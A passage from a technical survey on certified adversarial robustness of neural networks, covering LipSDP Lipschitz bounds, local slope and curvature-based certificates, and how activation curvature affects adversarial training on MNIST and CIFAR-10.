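for all vectors δ and e. In the real network the sum is never negative, so ‖W₂e‖² is at most ρ‖δ‖² and the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ. The condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Deeper networks add one vector e per layer but work the same way.

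Take the small network σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1). An input change d changes both pre-activations by d, and the output changes by e₁ − e₂. With both multipliers set to 1, the inequality follows from the identity

(e₁ − e₂)² = d² − (d − e₁ − e₂)² − 2e₁(d − e₁) − 2e₂(d − e₂).

None of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|. The layer product gives a bound twice as large, because each weight matrix has norm √2. The table compares the bounds that the formulas give for four activations.

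| Activation | Slope range | Layer product | LipSDP bound | True Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Sigmoid | [0, 1/4] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Absolute value | [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The product is exact for the absolute value. Between −1 and 1, one neuron has slope 1 and the other has slope −1, so their difference changes at rate 2. LipSDP's advantage here comes entirely from using the fact that ReLU and tanh never have negative slopes.

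LipSDP uses only the weights and the slope range, so a ReLU network and a tanh network with the same weights get the same bound, even if the tanh neurons are saturated at almost every input. LipSDP also ignores the biases. If both biases in the example were zero, the output would be zero for every activation function, but the bound would still be 1.

In the experiment where leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz constants than ReLU networks, the difference must have come from the weights learned in training. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) prove in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that narrowing a neuron's slope range never raises the LipSDP bound. Leaky ReLU's slope range lies inside ReLU's, so with the same weights its bound can't be higher.

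Fazlyab and colleagues list sigmoid's range as [0, 1], which is valid but loosens the LipSDP bound just as it does the layer product.

The main drawback of LipSDP is its running time. With one multiplier per neuron, it took 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. Using one multiplier per layer cut the time for the larger network to 473 seconds but gave a looser bound. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which took about 12 minutes. The method in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the sparse structure of the matrix to break the problem into smaller ones and gives exactly the same bound. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*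 (2025), such methods still scale much worse than the layer product.

### The error in the coupled version

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, which they presented as the most accurate. It relies on all neurons using the same activation, and assumes that the slope restriction also applies to the difference between two neurons' changes. Pauli and colleagues disproved this assumption with a counterexample using two ReLU neurons.

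One neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The other neuron's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The first pre-activation rises by 0.5 more than the second, but its output rises by 1 less. Dividing the output difference by the pre-activation difference gives −2, which is outside [0, 1]. The expression that should never be negative equals −3 here (the paper gives −2).

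The error can produce false certificates. For the small tanh network in the table, the coupled version accepts any positive number as a bound on the Lipschitz constant, although the true value is 0.93. Dividing a margin by a small enough bound would certify an arbitrarily large radius. The error does not affect the versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer.

### Constraints for sorting activations

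LipSDP can't be applied directly to MaxMin, because each output depends on two pre-activations. One workaround is to write MaxMin with ReLU:

- larger number: x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- smaller number: x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives MaxMin a Lipschitz bound of √2 instead of 1. The inequalities treat the two ReLU neurons as independent, although one is on exactly when the other is off. They therefore allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, in which case both outputs would copy x₁ and a change in x₁ would grow by a factor of √2.

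The replacement constraints rely on the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two vectors and that it preserves the sum of each group. Instead of the sum, the Householder activation preserves the part of the input perpendicular to its trainable vector v. The distance constraint has a separate multiplier for each group.

The table shows ℓ2 Lipschitz bounds for MaxMin networks with 64 neurons per layer, trained on adversarial MNIST examples. The largest gain among 200,000 random inputs is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

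| Layers | Largest sampled gain | New constraints | LipSDP with MaxMin written as ReLU | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 74 | 74 | 84 |
| 5 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 | 524 | 22,842 | – | 84,384 |

With five or more layers, the ReLU version gives a looser bound than the simple product, so a poor description of the activation can cancel out the benefit of a more sophisticated method. The new constraints always give a tighter bound than the product, but at 18 layers their bound is still 44 times the largest sampled gain. In the ℓ∞ norm, the product is much looser. For one score of the eight-layer network, the product bound is 122 million, compared with 9,632 for the new constraints.

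These bounds are useful for MaxMin networks trained without limits on their weights.

### Slopes near one input

A certificate for a single input only needs to account for the slopes that a neuron can have within its pre-activation interval. On [1.5, 2.5], tanh has slopes between 0.027 and 0.181, so the neuron's maximum gain is 5.5 times smaller than the global limit of 1. Sigmoid gets the same reduction in an equivalent network, where the interval is [3, 5] and the maximum slope falls from 0.25 to 0.045.

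A ReLU neuron has slope 1 everywhere on [1.5, 2.5], so restricting it to that interval doesn't lower its maximum slope. The maximum falls only if the neuron is off throughout the input region. LipSDP can still give a tighter bound if the neuron is known to be on throughout the region, because its minimum slope rises from 0 to 1. In the network σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), perturbations of up to 0.5 around x = 3 give the pre-activation intervals [3.5, 4.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. With ReLU, both slopes are 1 and cancel, so the local bound is 0. With tanh, the local bound is 0.180, close to the true local constant of 0.177. The global bound is 1 for both activations.

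A local Lipschitz bound is valid only in the region for which the verifier computed it. If that region has radius ε and the bound is L, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√2 · L). A larger ε raises the first limit but usually lowers the second, because wider intervals allow a greater range of slopes. The best ε balances the two limits.

### Deleting neurons that cannot change

For ReLU, the simplest local bound comes from deleting neurons that are certain to stay off near the input. In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) remove these neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiply the norms of the smaller matrices. For example, a first-layer neuron with a pre-activation of −2 and a weight vector of length 4 stays off for every perturbation shorter than 0.5. Deleting more neurons lowers the Lipschitz bound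 but shrinks the region in which it holds, so the method lets the user choose how many to delete. In a two-layer MNIST network, at most half the neurons in each layer were on for any test input, and the local bounds were typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives neurons a second way to become constant by using a clipped ReLU, whose output stays at a trainable threshold θ once its input exceeds θ. The clipped ReLU has the same shape as ParamRamp with η = 0, but the paper uses the flat region to shrink the weight matrices. It identifies the constant neurons with interval bounds.

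An example from their paper has three inputs, two hidden layers that multiply their inputs by 3, 2 and 1, and an output that adds the three results. For the input (1, −1, 0) and perturbations of up to 0.1, the bounds work out as follows:

- The global layer product is 3 · 3 · √3 = 15.6.
- With plain ReLU, only the second neuron in each layer is constant. Deleting it lowers the bound to 3 · 3 · √2 = 12.7.
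- With clipping at 1, the first neuron in each layer is constant too, because its pre-activation is at least 2.7. Only the third remains, and the bound falls to 1.

Clipping changes the function as well as the bound, so the network has to be trained with it. Huang and colleagues add a loss that rewards constant neurons and compute the local bound at every training step. They compare their method with BCP, an earlier training method based partly on a global bound. The table gives percentages for an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

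| Training and certification | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP, original bound | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| BCP, local bound added afterwards | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.8 |
| Trained with the local bound and clipping | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

On the same weights, the local bound gained half a percentage point. Most of the improvement needed new training, which also made the network more accurate and harder to attack. These figures do not show how much clipping contributed by itself. For the new network, a global bound certified 51.0% of images, and the local bound added 3.3 points.

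The new network had a smaller local bound than the BCP network, even though more of its neurons varied. Therefore, which neurons are constant matters more than how many are, just as the choice of neurons mattered in linearity grafting.

Clipping also works for MaxMin. Huang and colleagues cap the larger output from above and the smaller one from below. Their network reached 60.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier MaxMin network in their comparison reached 59.2%.

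### Narrowing the slopes layer by layer

Deleting constant neurons treats a neuron with a slope of at most 0.18 as if its slope could be 1. Xu and Sivaranjani instead give every neuron its own slope range in LipSDP. Their method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, goes through the layers in order:

1. It bounds how strongly each neuron's pre-activation can respond to the network's input.
2. It multiplies this bound by the radius of the region to get the neuron's pre-activation interval.
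3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that interval.
4. It uses these slopes to choose the layer's multipliers, and passes a matrix that summarises the layers so far on to the next layer.

Solving one small problem per layer makes the running time grow linearly with depth. The most accurate version, Acc, uses one multiplier per neuron, while Fast uses one per layer. CF replaces the semidefinite program with a formula, which generally gives looser bounds.

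Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the bounds tighten as the region shrinks, using a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons. The layer product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and the gain at the centre of the region, which is a lower bound on the true local constant, was 0.0015. The bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125. Acc dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast at 1/125, and both approached 0.0015 for the smallest regions.

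The sharp drop may occur because smaller slopes in early layers give narrower intervals in later layers, which in turn narrow the range of slopes there. Once no leaky ReLU neuron can change sign, every slope is known exactly and the network is linear in the region, so the bound can match the gain at the centre. Tanh's slope varies on every interval, so its bounds should tighten more gradually.

The gain was much smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained to keep its gradients small, the average certified radius over 20 sampled points was 6.14 times the radius from the layer product.

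Some of the slope ranges printed in the paper are wrong. For tanh, the formula takes the largest slope from the endpoint closer to zero, which fails if the interval contains zero. On [−1, 2] it gives 0.42, but the true maximum is 1. For standard ELU, the printed lower slope is 1 on every interval, although the slope at −2 is only 0.14. The paper's general definition, the smallest and largest slope on the interval, is correct, but the ELU results are proven bounds only if the software follows that definition instead of the printed formula. The sigmoid formula is valid, but it always uses 1/4 as the upper slope, even on intervals where the function saturates.

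The main experiments use ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU, so they don't test how much a saturating activation gains from local slopes in a whole network.

### Output changes that grow more slowly than the input

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, asks why tanh, ReLU and 4·sigmoid differ in robustness even though all three have a maximum slope of 1. One answer is that a saturating activation can't keep its maximum slope over a long distance. If a pre-activation changes by t, the output of tanh changes most when the input moves from −t/2 to t/2, so it can change by at most 2·tanh(t/2), which is always less than t. The table gives the largest possible output change for all three activations.

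| Change in pre-activation | ReLU | 4 × sigmoid | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 3.86 | 2.00 |

Chu bounds each layer by a concave function of the perturbation size, meaning a function whose slope never increases, and composes these functions through the network. In the three-layer tanh chain from the first section, with every weight equal to 2, the Lipschitz constant of 8 certifies a radius of 0.125 for a margin of 1. Composing the concave functions instead raises the certified radius to 0.142.

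That calculation applies Chu's layer rule to a single input. The paper's guarantee covers the average loss when the data distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance, so it doesn't give a certified radius for each image.

Concave limits depend on the size of a perturbation but not on the neuron's current pre-activation, so they are computed as if every change were centred on the steepest part of the curve, even when the neuron is saturated. A local slope bound does depend on the pre-activation, so it can certify a small gain for a saturated neuron, but over a wide interval around zero it applies the maximum slope of 1 to the whole interval.

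In the ℓ2 norm, the benefit also shrinks as the layer gets wider, because a perturbation can spread over many neurons and change each one only slightly. For a total pre-activation change of 1, tanh limits the output change to 0.92 with one neuron but 0.999 with a hundred. In the ℓ∞ norm, the limit stays at 0.92 for any number of neurons.

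## Smooth activations: certificates and training effects that depend on curvature

The Lipschitz bounds in the last section use only an activation's slope. If the slope changes gradually, a verifier can also use curvature. It starts from the network's actual gradient at the input, which is often much smaller than the worst-case gradient, and bounds how quickly that gradient can grow.

### A certificate from the gradient and its rate of change

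Let m be the margin over one rival class and g the length of the margin's gradient at the input. Suppose a number K is known such that the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance moved. At distance t from the input, the gradient's length is then at most g + Kt. Adding this up from 0 to r shows that the margin falls by at most g·r + K·r²/2. The prediction can't switch to the rival class before this reaches m, so the certified radius solves g·r + K·r²/2 = m:

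r = (√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K.

With several rival classes, the certificate is the smallest of their radii.

For a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, the curvature certificate gives a radius of 0.83 when K = 0.5 and 0.39 when K = 8. If the margin's global Lipschitz constant is 4, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.25, which is smaller than the curvature radius whenever K is below 24. When K is large, the curvature radius is roughly √(2m/K). Overestimating K a hundredfold therefore shrinks the radius about tenfold, while the same error in a Lipschitz constant would shrink the Lipschitz radius a hundredfold.

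### How slope and curvature enter K

Consider a network with one neuron per layer, w₃σ(w₂σ(w₁x)), and call the two pre-activations z₁ and z₂. Its second derivative is

w₃w₂w₁² · σ′(z₂)σ″(z₁) + w₃w₂²w₁² · σ″(z₂)σ′(z₁)².

Each term is the product of the curvature of one activation, the square of the gain from the input to that activation, and the gain from there to the output. If every weight is 2, the maximum slope is s and the curvature is h, then K is at most 16sh + 32s²h.

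| Activation | Maximum slope | Curvature | Bound on K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.58 |
| Softplus | 1 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Swish | 1.10 | 0.50 | 28 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.77 | 37 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 0.80 | 47 |

Softplus and tanh have the same maximum slope, so the layer product is the same for both, but the bound on K is three times larger for tanh. Sigmoid's low bound again depends on the scale of the weights. Rewriting the tanh network with sigmoid requires weights of 4, 8 and 4, and the bound is then 37, the same as for tanh.

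ReLU has no finite K because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. An activation can still have a finite K if only its second derivative is undefined at a point. For example, σ″ doesn't exist at zero for standard ELU, but the slope is continuous there, so the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) generalises this calculation to wide layers. Its bound on K is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term is the product of the activation's curvature, the squared product of norms and slopes up to that layer, and the largest gain from any one of the layer's neurons to the margin. The bound depends only on the weights and the pair of classes. Because it contains products of layer norms, some of them squared, it can become loose even faster with depth than an ordinary Lipschitz product.

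### Searching for the nearest boundary point

Singla and Feizi don't use the simple formula for r. They look for the point on the decision boundary that is closest to the input x₀. Finding it directly is a non-convex problem, so they minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + η · margin(x)

for a fixed number η and then adjust η. The squared distance has curvature 1 in every direction. As long as |η|·K is at most 1, the network's curvature can't outweigh it, and the problem is convex. Gradient steps can then find the global minimum, and the distance from x₀ to the final point is a certified radius.

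If this point lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point and the certificate is exact. For sigmoid networks trained normally on MNIST, the certificate was exact for at most 2% of test images. When training also penalised curvature, the share rose to 44% with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. The strongest penalty, on the four-layer network, lowered standard accuracy from 98.2% to 95.2%.

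Most of the paper's certificates guarantee only that the prediction won't change to the runner-up class. The average radii for random and least likely classes were larger, so the runner-up usually gives the smallest radius. For some images, though, a certificate against every class could have a smaller radius still.

### Training with a penalty on curvature

The bound on K is differentiable, so Singla and Feizi add γK to the training loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives results for sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST without adversarial examples. Accuracies are percentages, and the attacks and certificates use an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The last two columns give average certified radii over 150 correctly classified images.

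| Layers | γ | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Radius, CROWN | Radius, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.4 | 76.3 | 54.2 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 98.1 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 98.4 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 97.7 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 98.4 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 89.6 | 0.41 | 1.05 |

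Without the penalty, the curvature certificate beats CROWN only at two layers. At four layers it certifies no images at radius 0.5, although 83% withstand the attack, so the bound is very loose. The penalty raises certified accuracy to 89.6% and accuracy under attack from 83% to 91.7%, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from tighter bounds. The radius that CROWN certifies also roughly doubles, even though the penalty wasn't designed for CROWN.

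Singla and Feizi also train on adversarial examples found by solving a similar convex problem. Combining this training with the penalty raises the four-layer network's certified accuracy to 93.4%. When they train on these examples without the penalty, the bound on K averages about 344,000, while the largest curvature measured at test images averages 87. With the penalty at γ = 0.01, these figures fall to 10.2 and 1.7.

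The penalty almost removes the difference between sigmoid and tanh. In four-layer networks trained without adversarial examples, sigmoid's average radius is 16 times tanh's when γ = 0, but only 8% larger when γ = 0.01. The exact conversion between the two functions would suggest this result, because equivalent sigmoid and tanh networks have the same K and therefore the same penalty, whereas weight decay penalizes them differently.

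Singla and Feizi compare their training method with CROWN-IBP on MNIST at a larger ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The difference between the two softplus columns comes from the training and the certificate, since the activation is the same. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Layers | Softplus, curvature training | Softplus, CROWN-IBP | ReLU, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.8 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
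| 3 | 57.8 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 41.3 | 43.8 |

The lead over ReLU shrinks from 25 points to 9 as depth increases, because larger networks need a stronger penalty. With γ = 0.01, the four-layer softplus network has a certified accuracy of 6%. Raising γ to 0.07 increases certified accuracy to 53% but lowers standard accuracy from 97.8% to 95.6%.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the certified accuracy of a four-layer sigmoid network from 0% to 21% at radius 0.5. These fully connected networks classify only about half the images correctly, so the result provides little evidence about modern architectures.

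Singla and Feizi partly worked around ReLU's kink in two-layer networks. They bound each neuron's output above and below by quadratics over its pre-activation interval, then combine these bounds into a quadratic lower bound on the margin. On one MNIST network, their method gave an average certified radius of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN.

### Composing curvature bounds

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extend curvature bounds to convolutional and residual networks. Suppose one part of a network, with Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature bound K₁, feeds into another with L₂ and K₂. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole is the product of the two Jacobians. A change in the first Jacobian contributes at most L₂K₁. A change in the second contributes at most K₂L₁², because the perturbation reaches the second part L₁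 times larger and the first Jacobian then multiplies the result by up to L₁ again. The combined bound is therefore

K ≤ L₂K₁ + K₂L₁².

Applying this rule repeatedly gives a bound for any number of layers. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, K is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds, so it no longer grows exponentially with depth. For other networks, Entesari and colleagues compute the Lipschitz constants with a method that uses an activation's smallest slope as well as its largest.

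They also tighten the bound for individual inputs. A certificate only needs to compare the input with other points, not every pair of points. For tanh at a pre-activation of 2, no chord from that point has a slope above 0.582, although the global maximum slope is 1. This limit holds at any distance so, unlike a local Lipschitz bound, it doesn't require the verifier to choose a region first.

Entesari and colleagues use the closed formula for r, which needs only the margin, its gradient and K. The table compares their networks with two that rely on Lipschitz bounds, one trained with CRM, a method that rewards large Lipschitz certificates, and one built with SLL, the 1-Lipschitz residual design from the section on sorting activations. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, and radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

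| Architecture | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, six convolutional | CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| | Curvature | 61.2 | 49.5 | 17.0 |
| Six layers, fully connected | CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 12.6 |
| | Curvature | 62.1 | 52.1 | 29.2 |
| Four layers, 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| | SLL with curvature | 53.2 | 46.6 | 31.6 |

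The curvature method has the best result in every certified column, by 13 points in one case. But it changes both the training and the certificate, and the paper doesn't name the activation in these networks, so the gains can't be attributed to smoothness alone. All the results are well below the 70% or more that BRONet and LipNeXt reach at 36/255 with far larger networks.

A bound on K can also prove that a network is fragile. Moving against the margin's gradient lowers the margin by at least g·r − K·r²/2, so if g² is at least 2Km, a perturbation of length

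(g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K

is certain to reach the decision boundary. In the first example, with m = g = 1 and K = 0.5, this length is 2, so the true radius lies between 0.83 and 2. With K = 8, the condition fails and the formula gives no upper limit.

For one six-layer network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255. Their fragility proofs showed that at most 49.7% could be robust. The PGD attack lowered this limit to 48.5%, so the true robust accuracy is at most 1.3 percentage points above the certified figure. The network therefore misclassifies nearly all the uncertified images, either as they are or after a perturbation within this radius.

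### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Curvature also affects networks that researchers train on adversarial examples without computing any bounds. The following studies measure robustness with attacks, mostly at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, so their results are not certified guarantees.

Adversarial training usually leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising after accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with five activations. The table shows percent accuracy under the PGD attack. The last column uses the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images.

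| Activation | Curvature | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| ReLU | – | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| Swish | 0.50 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

The gap between training and test accuracy was 45 points for LiSHT and 7 for Swish. Nearly all of this difference came from Swish's lower training accuracy, because final test accuracy varied by only two points. ReLU had the highest test accuracy at the best checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, low curvature helped more at the end of training, when Swish reached 24.3% and ReLU 18.8%. With early stopping, the two were almost equal at 25.8% and 25.9%.

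The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect low curvature to make networks more robust. It approximates the network by a quadratic function near the input and derives the same formula for r as above. Measurements on the trained networks confirmed that activations with higher curvature gave the margin more curvature. However, in the formula, higher curvature reduces the radius only if the margin and gradient stay the same, and training with another activation changes both.

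In an experiment with Swish at different sharpness values α, the overfitting gap was a poor predictor of test accuracy. Accuracies are percentages measured under attack at the end of training.

| α | Curvature | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 33.1 |
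| 10 | 5 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 38.6 |

The network with the largest gap has the highest test accuracy. Singla and colleagues add that test accuracy falls again when α becomes very large and Swish approaches ReLU.

Maximum curvature can't fully explain overfitting either. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs has a kink, so its curvature is unbounded, yet its overfitting gap was only 4 points. For such functions, Singla and colleagues instead use the size of the jump in slope, which is 0.5 for this leaky ReLU and 1 for ReLU. This suggests that both the total change in slope and its abruptness matter.

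### The best curvature under attack

Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much higher curvatures with three families of activations of adjustable sharpness: softplus, Swish, and a third defined as x times the derivative of Swish. The families gave quite different accuracies at equal sharpness, but nearly the same accuracy at equal max |σ″|, up to about 15. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, was highest when max |σ″| was between 4 and 10.

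This range is 5 to 12.5 times GELU's curvature and 8 to 20 times that of ordinary Swish. Swish needs a sharpness between 8 and 20 to reach it. The table shows results, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Curvature | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.1 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.6 | 48.8 |
| ReLU | – | 85.2 | 51.4 |
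| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| Sharpened softplus | 7 | 86.7 | 54.6 |
| Sharpened Swish | 7 | 87.2 | 54.8 |

Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once. The same rise and fall appeared with two architectures, two datasets and three training methods, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, but it could easily explain the difference between the last two rows. ELU has a higher curvature than GELU and does 8.6 points worse, so curvature predicts performance poorly when the activations' shapes differ more.

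These results are consistent with those of Singla and colleagues, whose sharpest Swish had the best test accuracy in its table and has a curvature of 5, inside Yu and colleagues' range. Singla and colleagues recommend low curvature because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, while Yu and colleagues recommend higher curvature because it raises test accuracy.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal found further support in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), averaging three runs per setting. Ordinary softplus reached about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, ordinary Swish 47.5% and ReLU 48%. The best sharpened versions of softplus and Swish exceeded 49%. Their advantage over ReLU is only about one point, compared with three in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different training method.

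Yu and colleagues attribute the optimum to how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Very low and very high activation curvature both made the loss curve more sharply, which other research associates with worse performance on new data. They measured this in networks trained without adversarial examples, so it is indirect evidence about adversarial training. This curvature is also different from K, which describes how the margin curves as the input changes.

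The explanation has to involve training, because sharpening softplus or Swish doesn't let a network compute anything new. Both families satisfy σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx)/α, so a network with sharpness α can be turned into one with sharpness 1 that computes the same function by multiplying the first layer's weights and all hidden biases by α and dividing the last layer's weights by α. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about a ReLU with an adjustable slope and attribute any difference to optimisation.

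*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, December 2025) compares eleven activations in networks trained with three kinds of adversarial examples and two learning-rate schedules. Most alternatives beat ReLU in either standard accuracy or accuracy under attack, but none beat it in both. The comparison mainly uses FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step and often misses perturbations that PGD finds. The activations without a kink, including softplus, GELU, Swish and Mish, all have curvatures of about 1 or less, so the study doesn't test the range from 4 to 10. Its result is close to Yu and colleagues' finding that ReLU does better than most standard smooth activations.

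### What high curvature would do to a certificate

With the weights fixed, the bound on K is proportional to the activation's curvature. Raising Swish's curvature from 0.5 to 7 leaves its maximum slope unchanged but makes the bound 14 times larger. For a margin and gradient of 1, a 14-fold increase in K from 0.5 to 7 would reduce the certified radius from 0.83 to 0.41. The same increase from 8 to 112 would reduce it from 0.39 to 0.125, half the radius certified by the Lipschitz constant of 4.

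These figures assume fixed weights, but training changes them. Converting between sharpness values doesn't change the bound on K, so training with a penalty on K could in principle lead to the same network from either activation. But the penalty would discourage the sharp bends that adversarial training seems to favour.

Linear relaxation would be less precise on some intervals and more precise on others. The table shows the vertical distance between the tightest parallel lines around softplus.

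| Pre-activation interval | Softplus, curvature 0.25 | Softplus, curvature 7 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.031 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| [1, 2] | 0.019 | less than 10⁻¹² | 0 |

Around zero, softplus with a curvature of 7 is almost as hard to enclose as ReLU, and elsewhere it is almost exactly linear. Its certificates would therefore depend, like ReLU's, on how many pre-activation intervals contain zero and how wide those intervals are.

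Sharpening the activation may produce a more robust network to certify. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, sharpening Swish raised accuracy under attack from 48.1% to 54.8%, which raises the upper limit on certified accuracy. They did not certify any of these networks, and much of the extra robustness might remain unproved, as it did for Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher network.
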